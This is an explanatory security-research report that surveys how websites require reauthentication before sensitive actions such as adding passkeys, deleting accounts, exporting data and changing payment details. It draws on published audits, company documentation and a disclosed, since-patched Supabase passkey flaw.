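Three of the remaining six services (TikTok, Twitter and the domain registrar Porkbun) allowed only one passkey per account, so an intruder could not add one alongside the owner's. This protection is probably a side effect of a limited feature rather than a security measure. The researchers could not test the other three, because Apple creates passkeys automatically and the passkey features of WhatsApp and Yahoo did not work reliably.

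The objection to the 2018 email figure does not apply to these eight services. Their accounts had passwords when the testers added the passkeys, so each service could have asked for the password. This setup is also typical of the web, as Bhardwaj and Sastry found that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords.

A more serious problem is that in the main test the researchers registered a passkey just after logging in from the intruder's device, so any site with a recent-login window might have let them through. GitHub's result of "nothing" may apply only within its two-hour window, and other services in the table may have windows they don't advertise. The researchers also ran the test only once on each service. Eight of 13 is therefore best read as the maximum number of services that didn't protect passkey registration with reauthentication in 2024. The result for the other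 five is firmer, because they asked for reauthentication even straight after login.

Daffalla and colleagues note that an intruder could just as well use the owner's unlocked device with an active session, because he can store the new passkey on his own phone or on a security key. This variant is closer to the position of someone who has a session but no password. However, they do not report which services required proof in this variant or how old the sessions were. Repeating the test on day-old sessions would be the simplest way to improve on the table.

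Whom a reauthentication check stops depends on the kind of proof it requires. Google's password prompt would stop a person or program that has only the session, but not the intruder in this study, who had logged in with the password. Amazon's emailed code would stop both unless they could also read the owner's email, which a partner holding the owner's phone probably can.

Only the device or the cloud provider, not the website, can demand proof of identity when someone copies an existing passkey. The researchers could copy passkeys from one Apple device to another or obtain them through the owner's cloud account, and the copies worked on all 12 services they tried. A site can at best help the owner afterwards, by showing when someone last used each passkey and letting the owner cancel it.

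### Removing a passkey, and removing an intruder

An intruder can also delete the owner's passkeys. In the 2024 tests, this worked on 11 of 12 services, though on eBay only through a password reset. Only five of the 11 emailed the owner about the deletion. If the intruder does nothing else, the harm is limited, because the owner can log in with the password and create a new passkey.

It is unclear how many services require reauthentication before removing a passkey, because Daffalla and colleagues used a single entry for reauthentication before creating a passkey and before opening the passkey management page. The clear case is LinkedIn, which in a 2026 follow-up study required an emailed code to add a passkey, remove one, or end another device's session.

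Requiring reauthentication to remove a passkey is less clearly beneficial than requiring it to add one. It stops an intruder from locking the owner out, but the owner must also reauthenticate to remove an intruder's passkey, probably in a hurry, and cannot do so if the intruder has already changed the account's email address. One participant in the follow-up study liked LinkedIn's verification code because someone borrowing a device could not add a passkey without access to the inbox or phone. Another saw no benefit in a further code once an intruder was already in the account.

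Cancelling a passkey prevents new logins with it, but a session that the intruder has already started may continue. The researchers cancelled a passkey and checked the intruder's session after 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, then repeated the experiment with a password change. They ran each test only twice, so the times are approximate.

| The intruder's session had ended within | After removing the passkey | After changing the password |
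|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Amazon | Adobe, GitHub, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, PayPal, Roblox |
| 15 minutes | Intuit | Amazon, Target |
| 30 minutes | Google, Microsoft, PayPal, Target | Intuit |
| 60 minutes | Roblox | Samsung |
| Still active after 60 minutes | Adobe, GitHub, LinkedIn, Samsung | None |

The right-hand column shows whether a password change ended other sessions, which the password-change audit by Krause and colleagues could not determine for sites that announced nothing. On these 11 services it did, though not always quickly. Large companies that adopted passkeys early run all 11, so smaller sites may do worse.

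The middle column matters more for reauthentication. At Adobe and GitHub, the intruder's session was still active an hour after the owner removed the intruder's passkey. Neither site had required reauthentication when the tester added that passkey, so the intruder could have added another during that hour. Changing the password would have ended the session but left the passkey in place. Of the services tested, only eBay cancels passkeys when the password changes. The owner therefore has to both change the password and remove the passkey, but none of the services mentioned passkeys during a password reset.

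The 11 services in the timing table still gave account owners more control than the services in the 2018 study by Ghasemisharif and colleagues. Eight of the 11 had a button for ending other sessions, while Intuit, Microsoft and Samsung did not. Of the 95 services in the 2018 study, only ten let users manage their active sessions, and 71 offered no remedy that would lock an intruder out.

### Whether owners find the extra passkey

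A list of passkeys helps only if the owner can understand it. Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, in *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (2026), tested this on Google, PayPal and LinkedIn, three of the services that ask for proof of identity before adding a passkey. They gave 31 participants a test account containing an intruder's passkey and an active session from the intruder's phone, and asked them to investigate on behalf of a friend or client. To secure the account, participants had to remove the passkey, change the password and make sure the intruder's session ended. On Google, they also had to remove a recovery email address.

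None of the 31 participants managed all of it without help, even though all had at least a bachelor's degree and seven were consultants at a clinic that helps survivors of abuse secure their accounts. They needed help an average of twice per session. Twenty needed help identifying the intruder's passkey.

The pages caused much of the trouble. Google labelled both passkeys "iCloud Keychain", after the Apple service that stored them, and one participant concluded that they were a single passkey on two devices. Google's notification led people to a security wizard that did not cover passkeys. Thirteen participants completed it, and six of them then considered the account secure. Six participants also wrongly believed that changing the password would remove the passkeys.

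LinkedIn's emailed code was a poor warning. LinkedIn sends no notice after someone adds a passkey, so the email with the code is the only message the owner receives. It gives the date, browser and location of the request but does not mention passkeys, and one participant thought it was about a password change. An email that named the action would both let the owner verify their identity and tell them what someone had attempted.

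Participants received help, so people at home would probably do worse. The study weakens the case for relying on notifications and settings pages instead of reauthentication, as Intuit, Microsoft, Roblox and Target appeared to do in 2024. It doesn't show that reauthentication is useless, because the scenario assumed that the intruder could read the LinkedIn code. In practice, that code would have kept out anyone without access to the inbox.

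### Larger studies of passkeys

Researchers have examined passkeys on many more sites than these, but mostly to answer other questions. Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons recorded the experience of finding, setting up, using and removing passkeys on 111 websites between January and May 2025. Their conference poster says the experience "varies significantly" between sites. Ramat's December 2025 thesis, *A Systematic Study of Passkey User Experience Consistency*, which appears to use the same data, calls it generally consistent, with more variation among lower-ranked sites. Both mention recurring security problems, but the consistency of the experience doesn't show whether sites require reauthentication for passkey changes.

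These tests are difficult to automate. In August 2025, the web standards body W3C published a draft for a fixed address where a site can list its pages for creating and managing passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry found such an address on only 12 of 100,000 sites. Without one, a crawler would have to log in and search the settings menus, as human testers do.

*The State of Passkeys* (Jannett, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest security test. The researchers collected data on 872 sites with passkeys and attacked 103 of them. Eighteen had a critical flaw and 53 had at least one high-severity flaw. Neither figure is a count of sites that fail to reauthenticate.

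The paper's figures are mostly counts of sites that check passkeys badly. When a user logs in with a passkey, the site sends a random value called a challenge, and the user's device signs it with a secret key. The site then has to verify the signature and confirm that the challenge is the one it sent. According to KuppingerCole's *103 passkey deployments*, an analyst's summary of the paper, five of the 103 sites never verified the signature and 22 did not properly validate the challenge. On the sites that skipped the signature check, the researchers could log in to other people's test accounts. An intruder who exploits this flaw does not need an existing session, and a password prompt in the settings menu would not prevent the login.

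A site can have either weakness without the other. GitHub or Microsoft, for example, could verify every signature correctly and still let a logged-in visitor add a passkey without reauthenticating. The two weaknesses also seem to be common on different kinds of sites. Missing checks on two-factor settings were more common among less popular sites in 2021, whereas KuppingerCole reports that higher-ranked sites were more susceptible to the passkey flaws, perhaps because they have more ways to log in and more old code to maintain.

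Jannett and colleagues report major differences in how sites let users add and delete passkeys, and some sites allowed no deletion or no second passkey. The flaws they found could also undermine reauthentication. If a site accepts a passkey as proof before a sensitive action and checks it with the same faulty code it uses at login, it will show the prompt but accept a forged response. An auditor who walks through the site with a genuine passkey would record that action as protected by reauthentication.

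## Account deletion and data export in studies of privacy rights

Security researchers have tested password changes, email changes and new passkeys, but most have not tested account deletion or data export. The evidence on these two actions comes mainly from researchers studying other questions. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right to obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them, to transfer some of it to a competitor, and to have it erased. One group of researchers sends companies such requests and checks whether they comply. Another studies "dark patterns", interface designs that steer users towards what benefits the company, and has found many of them on the pages where people try to delete their accounts.

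Both groups visit the pages that an auditor of reauthentication would want to see, but the identity check is one detail among many for them. They seldom record what proof a service required or how long ago the researcher had logged in. Some also count the check as part of the user's burden. In a study that counts the steps needed to close an account, for example, a site would look slightly better if it dropped its password prompt.

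### Deleting an account

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *How Are Your Zombie Accounts?*, sampled 60 popular phone apps from October 2021 rankings, half from Chinese app stores and half from Google's US store. They registered an account on each app, used it for at least half an hour and then tried to delete the account. Eight apps had no self-service deletion. Twenty-two of the other 52 (42%) had an authentication step for deletion.

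Liu and colleagues do not break down the 22 by kind of proof, so some may have asked for a password and others for a texted code or something weaker. The count may also miss prompts that are skipped after a recent login, because a test could begin after only half an hour's use. The true number is therefore more likely to be above 22 than below it. Apple had just announced that apps must let users delete their accounts in the app, so many deletion pages are probably newer than this count.

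Rupp, Syrmoudis and Grossklags (2022), in *Leave No Data Behind*, give more detail about an earlier date. They chose 90 services popular worldwide or in Germany, opened accounts in December 2019, fed them personal data for six weeks and asked for deletion in March 2020. Thirty-seven of the 90 (41%) required at least one further step to prove identity:

| Further step before deletion | Services |
|---|---|
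| Entering the password again | 27 |
| Clicking a link in an email | 9 |
| Typing the account's email address | 4 |
| Giving personal details such as a name, address or date of birth | 5 |

The rows add up to 45 because some services asked for more than one thing. Only the password and the emailed link would stop an intruder who has access to the session and nothing else. The intruder can usually find the email address and personal details on the settings page, where Gavazzi and colleagues found personal data on all 50 sites they inspected. One service in the last row asked for an address that the researchers had never entered, so it had nothing to compare the answer with.

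The 41% and the 42% among apps have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. Only 62 of the 90 services let logged-in users delete their accounts. For the other 28, the researchers had to write to the company, and a logged-in session does not help much with that.

At most nine of the 37 services relied only on the two weak steps, so between 28 and 36 required a password or an emailed link. All 27 password prompts probably belong to the 62 services with a deletion option, since a password prompt makes little sense in reply to a letter. The emailed links could belong to either group. If all the password prompts do belong to the 62, roughly 27 to 36 of those services (44% to 58%) required a password or an emailed link for deletion in March 2020.

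Together, the two studies suggest that around half of popular services asked logged-in users to prove their identity before deleting an account. That is far below the share that did so before a password change.

The newest observations come from *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, which recorded account verification before deletion on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. It doesn't show whether smaller services have followed. *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites* (Habib, Zou and colleagues, 2019) examined how easily people could find and use deletion options. *Understanding Account Deletion and Relevant Dark Patterns on Social Media* (Schaffner, Lingareddy and Chetty, 2022) analysed 490 screens from the top 20 social media platforms in the United States. Neither of these two earlier studies gives a count of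 identity checks among its main findings, so they don't add to the figures above.

### Two ways to get a copy of the data

At some services, users request their data by pressing a button in the account and later download a file. At others, they write to the company, and staff put together a reply. A logged-in session may be enough to get the download, but a written request usually depends on the owner's email account, which the session alone doesn't give access to.

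Written requests for personal data are still common among popular sites. In *Access Your Data... If You Can*, Löbel, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) searched 166 of the 500 most popular websites in July and August 2023 for ways to request a copy of personal data. They found 265 request mechanisms, of which 24% were email addresses, 26% were forms, 8% were buttons that started a request, and 3% were buttons that downloaded the data immediately.

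The three researchers did not count identity checks, and their method would have missed many. They left confirmation emails unanswered to spare the companies work, so they never saw what a site required next. They do remark that most sites without automated replies require at least a confirmation from the registered email address.

In *Data Portability between Online Services*, Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues (2021) asked 182 services for their data between January and September 2020. Of the 135 services that sent an export in time, 104 required some authentication and 31 required none.

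Neither number measures what someone could do with a logged-in session. The researchers counted ordinary login details as authentication, so the 104 would include a site that let any logged-in user download everything. Most of the 31 services emailed the data in reply to an emailed request, so those exports didn't involve a session. A company might send the file to a stranger who writes from another address, but the researchers did not test this. Löbel and colleagues list several earlier studies that did obtain other people's data through access requests. Seven of the 135 services required two factors, but these too may have asked for the second one at login.

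The follow-up, *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024), tracked 129 services from 2020 to 2022, of which roughly 100 delivered an export each year. The number that required no authentication went from 21 to 30 to 27, and the number that required two factors from 3 to 7 to 5. These changes are too small to suggest a trend. The more popular services required more factors, which fits the pattern for two-factor settings, where checks were also more common among top-ranked sites.

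The most useful figures in the follow-up concern where the file ends up:

| How the export arrived | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the service's own site | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| Download link in an email | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| In the email itself or attached to it | 32% | 37% | 46% |
| Letter | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Someone who has taken over a user's session can download an export file from the service's own site, unless the site asks them to reauthenticate first. Access to the session isn't enough to open a file sent by email, but anyone who can read the inbox can open it, perhaps years later. By 2022, nearly half of the exports arrived by email, though it seems unlikely that many companies chose this method to keep out session thieves.

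### Seven large services, at the request and at the download

Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, unusually list authentication for the request and for the download separately. They examined November 2023 exports from seven services, using the accounts of two people who had mostly been customers for a decade or more.

| Service | To request the export | To download it | How the user learned that it was ready |
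|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Login and the password again | Login and the password again | Email |
| Amazon | Login and a second factor | Login and a second factor | Email |
| Apple | Login and a second factor | Login and a second factor | Email |
| LinkedIn | Login and several factors | Login and several factors | Email |
| Microsoft | Login and several factors | No further proof listed | Immediate download |
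| Facebook | Login | No further proof listed | Email or in the app |
| WhatsApp | Login | No further proof listed | In the app |

Google is the only service that clearly required reauthentication, because Pöhn and Gruschka list an additional password for it. Facebook and WhatsApp clearly did not. For the other four, "a second factor" could mean that the service asked for a fresh code before the export, or that the user had entered one only at login. Only a fresh code would stop someone who had taken over a session. Microsoft more likely asked for one, since the researchers complain of emailed codes that never arrived while they were trying to make the request.

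The missing check matters more at Facebook than at WhatsApp, whose export contained a handful of short files. Facebook's export included locations, logins and browser cookies going back to 2011 or 2012. One of the Amazon exports contained 15,906 files. The Amazon data included every search made in the shop since the account was opened, voice recordings, and records of old sessions that still seemed to be active. An intruder would need a long time to collect as much by browsing the account page by page.

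Requiring reauthentication at the download protects more than requiring it at the request. Microsoft's export was ready within five minutes, but the others took from a few hours to most of a week. Suppose an account owner enters her password to request her data on Monday, then forgets about it. If the service checks only at the request, anyone who gets into her session on Thursday can download the file. If it checks only at the download, an intruder could request the file but not open it, and the email saying it is ready might alert her.

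Sites can also limit how long the file stays available. Löbel and colleagues found that the games company Epic Games gave users three days to download a finished export and allowed one request every 90 days. EA, another games company, gave them 24 hours and did not email them when the file was ready. A short download period gives a thief less time to find the file, but the researchers classed both companies' practices as dark patterns. They had some justification, because an owner who misses Epic's three days has to wait about three months to try again.

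### When a check becomes an obstacle

Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to make it easier for people to use their rights. Löbel and colleagues read this as a ban on hurdles, and would presume a violation where a company makes access considerably harder "without objective reasons". They sorted their findings using a list of deceptive designs from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The list includes a category called "Longer Than Necessary". A second EU law, the Digital Services Act, has prohibited deceptive interface designs since February 2024, which gives companies more reason to remove steps from these pages. All the counts above except the one from 2026 were made before that date.

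Design researchers distrust extra steps with good reason. Companies make money from active accounts, and people who meet enough obstacles give up. Schaffner and colleagues surveyed 200 social media users and found that over a third of their attempts to delete an account were not completed. Abandoned accounts are also a security problem. Liu and colleagues cite Myspace and Google+, where breaches exposed the data of people who may not have logged in for years. If a user can't get past a password prompt because she has forgotten her password, her data stays on the site, where a later breach could expose it.

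An intruder who deletes an account may destroy years of messages and photographs, while typing a password to confirm the deletion takes the real owner a few seconds. Rupp and colleagues, who are privacy researchers, recommend that every service require at least one further authentication step before erasing data, and they consider 41% too few. The case for a check is stronger for exports, because the right of access is meant to give people control over their data, and a service that gives the file to an intruder reduces that control.

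Research that criticizes obstacles to account deletion can still accept reauthentication. For *Identifying Dark Patterns in User Account Disabling Interfaces*, Kelly and Rubin (2024) recorded their attempts to close accounts on 25 social networks. An early version of the work, *Dark Pattern Typology* (2022), defines "Temporary Obstruction" as making users do things that should not be necessary. *Struggling to cancel an online service*, published in The Conversation, reports that nine of the 25 sites did this, for instance by making users chat with an employee or reply to an email to confirm. But the same article recommends a two-step process in which users click an easily found button and then either confirm on a neutral screen or enter their password.

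The researchers consider a password prompt acceptable but an emailed confirmation an obstruction. This makes sense for the user, who can enter a password without leaving the page but has to go elsewhere to open an email. For security, though, it is odd to rank a neutral confirmation screen above an emailed link, because only the link stops someone who lacks access to the user's email.

A better way to sort the steps is by whether they can block anyone. Among the 52 apps with self-service deletion, 34 showed the user a notification and 16 asked for a reason, and neither step could have kept an intruder out. The electronics company Xiaomi made users wait 60 seconds before they could request their data, which an intruder can also do. Löbel and colleagues suggest that the timer may protect the site from floods of automated requests, but they acknowledge that they can't tell the intent from the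 outside. Booking.com asked for a booking number, which shuts out account holders who have never booked anything.

Maastricht University's *The Instagram zombie accounts* (2023) points out that a little friction can keep users from deleting an account by accident, and that the line between this and manipulation is hard to draw. Preventing accidental deletion is unrelated to stopping intruders, and a confirmation screen is enough for it.

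Even a well-chosen check will sometimes block the account's owner. Because of the problems at Microsoft, Pöhn and Gruschka obtained only one export from their two users. People who signed up through Facebook may have no password to enter, and people who have lost both their password and access to their old inbox can pass neither of the usual checks. To protect these users without blocking their requests, a service has to offer another form of proof. In practice, this often means involving staff, which returns users to the slow written process that design researchers complain about.

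### Waiting periods

A service can also protect an account without asking for proof of identity, by delaying deletion and letting the user cancel it. If an intruder deletes the account and the service keeps the data for 30 days, the owner can log in within that time and restore everything.

In March 2020, waiting periods were less common than immediate deletion. Of the 83 services that confirmed a deletion to Rupp and colleagues, 54 erased the data the same day and 25 waited between 7 and 90 days, with a median of 30. Nineteen services stated that the user could cancel during the wait, for example by logging in or writing to customer support. Among the apps, 22 of 52 told users how long deletion would take. The average was about 15 days and the longest a year, but only a few apps let users change their minds. On the social media platforms in *Available but Not Usable*, the waiting period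 was 30 days, and logging in could cancel the request.

Some services required neither a delay nor further proof before deleting an account. The totals from Rupp and colleagues imply that 43 of the 62 services with a deletion option erased the account immediately. Only 37 services in the whole study required further proof, so at least six of the 43 must have let anyone who was logged in delete the account immediately. The number could be as high as 35, because the published figures do not show how many of the 43 required proof.

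A waiting period protects an account's owner only if she learns of the deletion request in time and can still log in to cancel it. Of the 62 services, 30 sent an email straight after the request, and the other 32 did not. Without an email, someone who opens an account twice a year will probably miss a 30-day waiting period. If an intruder changes the email address and password before requesting deletion, the owner can't cancel in the usual way and may have to rely on customer support.

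Easy cancellation can also work against the owner. If logging in is enough to cancel a deletion, a former partner who knows the password can prevent the account from being deleted. Owners can cancel a deletion by mistake too, and Rupp and colleagues mention unintentional cancellation as one of the ways the process differs between services.

Design researchers object to waiting periods as well. *About Engaging and Governing Strategies* (2023), a study of four social networks, found that none of them allowed immediate deletion and coded this as a "Forced Grace Period". Kelly and Rubin list easy reactivation among the strategies that draw people back. Their strongest examples are four sites that offered reactivation indefinitely and so never permanently deleted the account or its data. This is much longer than an owner needs to recover an account from an intruder. Rupp and colleagues suggest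 about 30 days as a compromise, if the service describes the period neutrally and does not use it to talk people out of leaving.

Unlike a password prompt, a waiting period does not lock out users who lack a credential. However, it keeps every departing user's data on the company's servers for another month, including the data of people who are leaving because they do not trust the company with it.

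An export cannot be undone in a similar way, because the owner cannot take back what someone else has already read. A delay would help only if the service warned the owner when somebody requested the export and let her cancel it before it was ready. The notices that Pöhn and Gruschka list came when the data was available. At a service with no check on the download, an intruder who was still logged in could collect the data as soon as the owner was notified.

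## Company documentation and source code, with payment methods as the main case

Adding a payment method is the only one of the seven sensitive actions that no published audit appears to have tested across a range of sites. In a 2018 study, Kayak's iPhone app asked for the Facebook password before showing payment information, but that is only one app. The evidence therefore has to come from companies' own help pages, developer guides and, for some login software, source code.

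A few studies come close to covering reauthentication for payment methods. *Dual-Technique Privacy & Security Analysis for E-Commerce Websites* (2024) assessed 90 shopping sites and found that none required multi-factor login and all validated card numbers. Validation helps to catch typing errors and invented cards, but it wouldn't stop a thief with a genuine stolen card. Baymard, which studies the usability of online shops, has 525 annotated screenshots of saved-card pages from its benchmark of 344 sites. Somebody could search them for password boxes, but the annotations concern ease of use. *Does the Online Card Payment System Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, 2018) analysed hundreds of websites and concluded that the security of online card payments was inadequate, but it covered the payment itself, not the customer's account settings.

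### Adding a card

Amazon's *Manage Payment Methods* tells customers to open "Your Payments", choose to add a payment method and follow the on-screen instructions. They can also enter a new card during checkout, and Amazon then saves it for later orders. In Shop, the app for Shopify's payment service Shop Pay, customers scan the card or type in its number. Neither company mentions a password or code at this step. The on-screen instructions could still include one, so the omission doesn't show that customers can add a card without reauthenticating.

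A shop has some reason not to require reauthentication for adding a card. An intruder has to get the card from elsewhere, and with a stolen card he could just as well open his own account. Someone else's account may still be useful to him, because an old account with a normal history probably attracts less suspicion. In that case the cardholder loses the money and the account's owner has to explain the order.

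### Buying with a card already on file

If an account has a stored card, anyone using a logged-in session can spend the owner's money unless the site asks for verification. Google documents these checks in unusual detail for Google Play, its app store. By default, users must verify every purchase, for instance with their account password, a fingerprint or the phone's PIN. On a phone, they can instead let each verification last 30 minutes or turn verification off, though Google warns that anyone who turns it off is responsible for unauthorised charges. Purchases in apps for children aged 12 and under always require verification.

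Purchases in a browser follow a separate setting, which applies wherever the user is logged in to play.google.com. By default, it also requires verification for every purchase. Google's instructions for changing it are to open the settings, select an option and click "Update". They don't mention a password, although the Android TV instructions say the user will need one. If the web setting has no such check, anyone with access to a logged-in session can turn verification off and then make purchases. A tester could check this in a few minutes with one account.

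The bank or payment method often has its own check in addition to the shop's. Google distinguishes its own verification from that of a payment method, such as UPI in India or Pix in Brazil, which it does not control. In some regions, users can set Google Play to skip its own check when the payment method has one. Amazon warns customers of Amazon Pay, its checkout service for other shops, that it may redirect them to their bank, which then asks for a one-time code or for approval in its app.

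In Europe, many of these prompts exist because of payment law. Amazon's *PSD2 and Strong Customer Authentication*, a guide for merchants, explains that authentication under the rules uses something the customer knows, possesses or is, and that low-risk transactions can be exempt. For cards, the usual mechanism is 3-D Secure, which shoppers may know as "Verified by Visa". Whether a transaction requires verification depends on the location of the bank that issued the card, according to Amazon's *The latest news on PSD2 and Strong Customer Authentication*. An auditor with a German card might therefore record a request for a code where an auditor with an American card records none, on the same site and for the same purchase, and neither result would show the shop's own policy.

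A bank's check has a clear advantage over the shop's because the bank uses its own contact details for the customer. An intruder who has changed the email address and phone number at the shop still doesn't receive the code, unless the bank emails it to an inbox the intruder can read. The check can also alert the owner. Amazon's *Payment Verification for Digital Orders*, a British help page, describes orders that stay on hold until the buyer verifies the payment method, and lapse after seven days if the buyer doesn't. Amazon asks customers to contact it if they get such a request for an order they did not place.

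### New addresses and new bank accounts

An intruder who buys goods with a stored card usually wants them delivered somewhere else. Amazon's *Add, Delete, and Manage Addresses* describes no check when a customer adds an address, but the customer must confirm the payment card number on the next order to that address. Foot Locker's *How do I change my billing and shipping addresses* describes a similar rule, under which customers who add or edit an address must verify their saved cards again at checkout.

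OWASP recommends requiring the user's current credentials here. A shop can ask for the full card number instead if it displays only the last few digits, because someone using the session then can't see the rest. This check won't stop a relative who has access to the owner's wallet, and Amazon's description doesn't cover orders paid from a gift-card balance, which have no card number to confirm.

It makes sense to run the check when the customer places an order, since nothing is lost until the goods ship. But an auditor who adds an address without buying anything would miss the check and record "no gate".

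Amazon restricts changes to the bank account that receives a seller's earnings. Amazon's *Add, update, view, and verify your bank account information* describes a three-day hold on transfers after any change, which only the primary account owner can make. Amazon imposes the same delay on British merchants who use Amazon Pay. According to a guide that Ebury, a payments company, wrote for its customers, Amazon also asks for the number of the currently linked bank account to verify that the seller is the real account holder.

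Asking for the old account number is a form of reauthentication, while the hold only gives the seller time to notice the change. That time may be shorter than it seems. Connor_Amazon, an Amazon employee posting on the company's seller forum, says sellers can now keep several bank accounts on file and switch between them without a new hold once each has been through its three days. An intruder who got past the other checks might add his account, wait out the hold, and switch to it just before a payment, so the seller would have to spot the extra account before then. The hold also inconveniences honest sellers, whom Amazon advises not to change their details within three days of a scheduled payment.

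### Documented gates compared

GitHub and Google protect non-payment settings very differently. GitHub treats certain actions as sensitive for everyone and asks for proof of identity whenever the two-hour window has run out. Its examples include changing an email address, authorising a third-party application, adding an SSH key (a credential for reaching code without the website) and creating an access token for a program. All of these can let a new person or system into the account. Users can prove their identity with a password, passkey, security key, authenticator code or approval in GitHub's phone app, but not with a texted code.

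Google's *Stronger protection for sensitive account actions* (2022) announced a "Verify it's you" prompt for users of Workspace, its service for organisations, who attempt a sensitive action from a session that Google judges risky. Google's *Stronger protection for additional sensitive actions taken in Gmail* (2023) extended the prompts to personal accounts and to the settings for filters, forwarding addresses and IMAP, which lets other programs read the mailbox. An attacker could use a forwarding address to receive the owner's password-reset links and a filter to hide the warnings.

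Google also says in its current guide for Workspace administrators that users "sometimes" get a challenge when they try to download account data, change recovery details or turn off two-factor login. A phone or security key added less than seven days earlier does not count as proof, so an intruder who has just enrolled his own phone can't use it to pass the challenge.

Smaller companies also document such checks. Geocodio, an address-lookup service, requires users to enter their current password before changing it or adding a second factor, and then does not ask again for 60 minutes.

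In the table, a blank cell means that the company's documentation does not address the point.

| Service and action | When a check applies | Proof | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: adding a card | | | |
| Shop: adding a card | | | |
| Google Play: buying on a phone | Every purchase, by default | Password, fingerprint, face or screen lock | One purchase, or 30 minutes if the user chooses |
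| Google Play: buying in a browser | Every purchase, by default | | |
| Amazon: using a new delivery address | Next order to that address | Card number | |
| Foot Locker: adding or editing an address | Next checkout with a saved card | Card verification | |
| Amazon: changing a seller's bank account | Every change, with a three-day hold | | |
| Google: Gmail filters, forwarding and IMAP | If the session looks risky | A second factor, such as a code | |
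| Google Workspace: data download, recovery details, turning off two-factor login | If the session looks risky | Varies with the user | |
| GitHub: email change, SSH key, access token, third-party application | Always, outside the window | Password, passkey, security key, phone app or authenticator code | Two hours, restarted by each sensitive action |
| Geocodio: password change, new second factor | Always, outside the window | Password | 60 minutes |

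These documents state policy, and what a user experiences may differ. Google's guide describes an occasional challenge before a data download, but the people whose exports Pöhn and Gruschka studied in November 2023 had to enter their password both to request the file and to download it. Google may treat personal and work accounts differently, or it may have changed its rules since. Prompts can also differ between users in the same organisation, because an administrator can switch the prompt off for a single user for ten minutes.

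In 2024, testers could add a passkey on GitHub without further proof, but GitHub's documentation doesn't make clear whether the two-hour window was the reason. GitHub doesn't list adding a passkey as a sensitive action, but it presents the list only as a set of examples.

Help pages are most reliable when they describe an inconvenience. Amazon would have little reason to warn sellers that it holds their money for three days if it didn't. Omissions are the least reliable evidence, because companies write these pages to help customers finish a task, not to list every prompt.

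### How software defaults spread

Many sites use third-party login software, and its default settings apply unless the site's owner changes them. Redmine, a project management program, has long been able to ask for the password before sensitive administrative actions, but the check was off by default and absent from the administration pages. In the 2026 request *Enable sudo mode by default*, Maeda pointed out that administrators were therefore unlikely to discover it unless they read an example configuration file. The project has since marked the request as fixed, but existing sites will benefit only when they install a version that includes the change.

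Supabase, which provides databases and login services to app developers, lets them require users to reauthenticate before changing a password. According to Supabase's *Password security*, this requirement doesn't apply to sessions less than 24 hours old, and if the developer leaves the option off, any logged-in user can change the password at any time. To reauthenticate a user, Supabase sends a code to their email address, or to their phone if they have no confirmed email address.

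A company that provides a login service can also change what its customers' sites require. In *Supabase MFA-Related Issue with Password Reset Functionality*, a developer reports that users of his app began getting an error when they tried to reset their passwords. According to the message, users with a second factor needed an "AAL2" session, one in which they had already used that factor, to change their email address or password. The app had worked seven or eight weeks earlier, and the developer, who took the error for a bug, suspected a change at Supabase. If he was right, Supabase had added a requirement to his app that he had not chosen.

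*Changing the password and the email*, a lesson from a programming course, explains that the login library Better Auth requires the current password for every password change, so developers cannot leave the check out. Other products have only recently added built-in support for further checks. AuthKit, a login service that WorkOS sells to software companies, gave every action in a session the same level of trust until July 2026. Before then, a developer who wanted a further check before account deletion had to log the user out or build something separate.

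WorkOS's *Step-up authentication* (2026) describes the new mechanism. AuthKit records when the user last actively logged in, and renewing the session in the background does not update that time. Before a sensitive action, the site checks whether the login is older than a limit the developer has chosen, such as five minutes. If it is, AuthKit prompts the user to authenticate again and then returns them to the same session. With a limit of zero, the user must reauthenticate every time.

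Developers must select which actions the new feature protects and set the limit before it takes effect. Its strength also depends on how users log in, because AuthKit repeats the original method. Users who logged in with a password must retype it, while those who logged in through another company are sent back to that company. If that company doesn't ask them to prove their identity again, an existing session there may be enough, as it usually was in the 2018 Facebook tests.

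### The missing check in Supabase's passkey code

Source code can reveal missing checks that no help page would mention. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in Supabase's login software that would let anyone with a valid session token (which does the same job as a session cookie) add a passkey to the account.

According to Anthropic's *Passkey registration requires no step-up authentication*, the software handled registration in two requests, one to begin and one to finish. Both checked that the token was valid, and neither required a password, a recent login or a second factor. Adding an ordinary second factor did involve a stricter check. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore

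1. ask the server to begin registering a passkey,
2. create the passkey on his own security key, and
3. send the result back, which the server would store in the victim's account.

Even if the victim then changed her password and ended every session, the attacker could still log in with his passkey. A password prompt on the site's own settings page might not have helped, because the attacker could send both requests directly to the login server.

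The fingerprint or PIN prompt that normally appears when someone creates a passkey comes from the device that will hold it. When an attacker adds the passkey, that device is his own, so the prompt does not confirm that he is the account owner. He may not even need a device. Helme, a security researcher whose company sells protection against malicious scripts, built a demonstration page on which a script generates the keys itself and registers them as soon as the page loads, without any prompt to the user. This works because most sites do not require proof of what kind of device created a passkey, since requiring it would shut out popular password managers. Helme's own service, Report URI, requires the current password before it accepts a new passkey.

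Anthropic's finding came from static analysis, which examines code without running it, and Anthropic reported that nobody had yet reproduced the attack on a working system. The finding therefore shows what the code appeared to allow, but not whether anyone lost an account or how many sites were exposed. Developers had to turn passkeys on, and Supabase (2026) announced the public beta on 28 May, two weeks after Anthropic's report. Supabase released a patch on 4 June, a week into the beta, and Anthropic published the details on 18 August.

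The patch's requirements are less clear. Supabase's developer guide, *Passkey authentication*, states only that users must be signed in to register a passkey. A separate Supabase reference page mentions AAL2 in connection with managing passkeys. If the rule resembles the one in the error message about password resets, it applies only to people who have enrolled a second factor, and a session would still be enough to add a passkey to an account without one.

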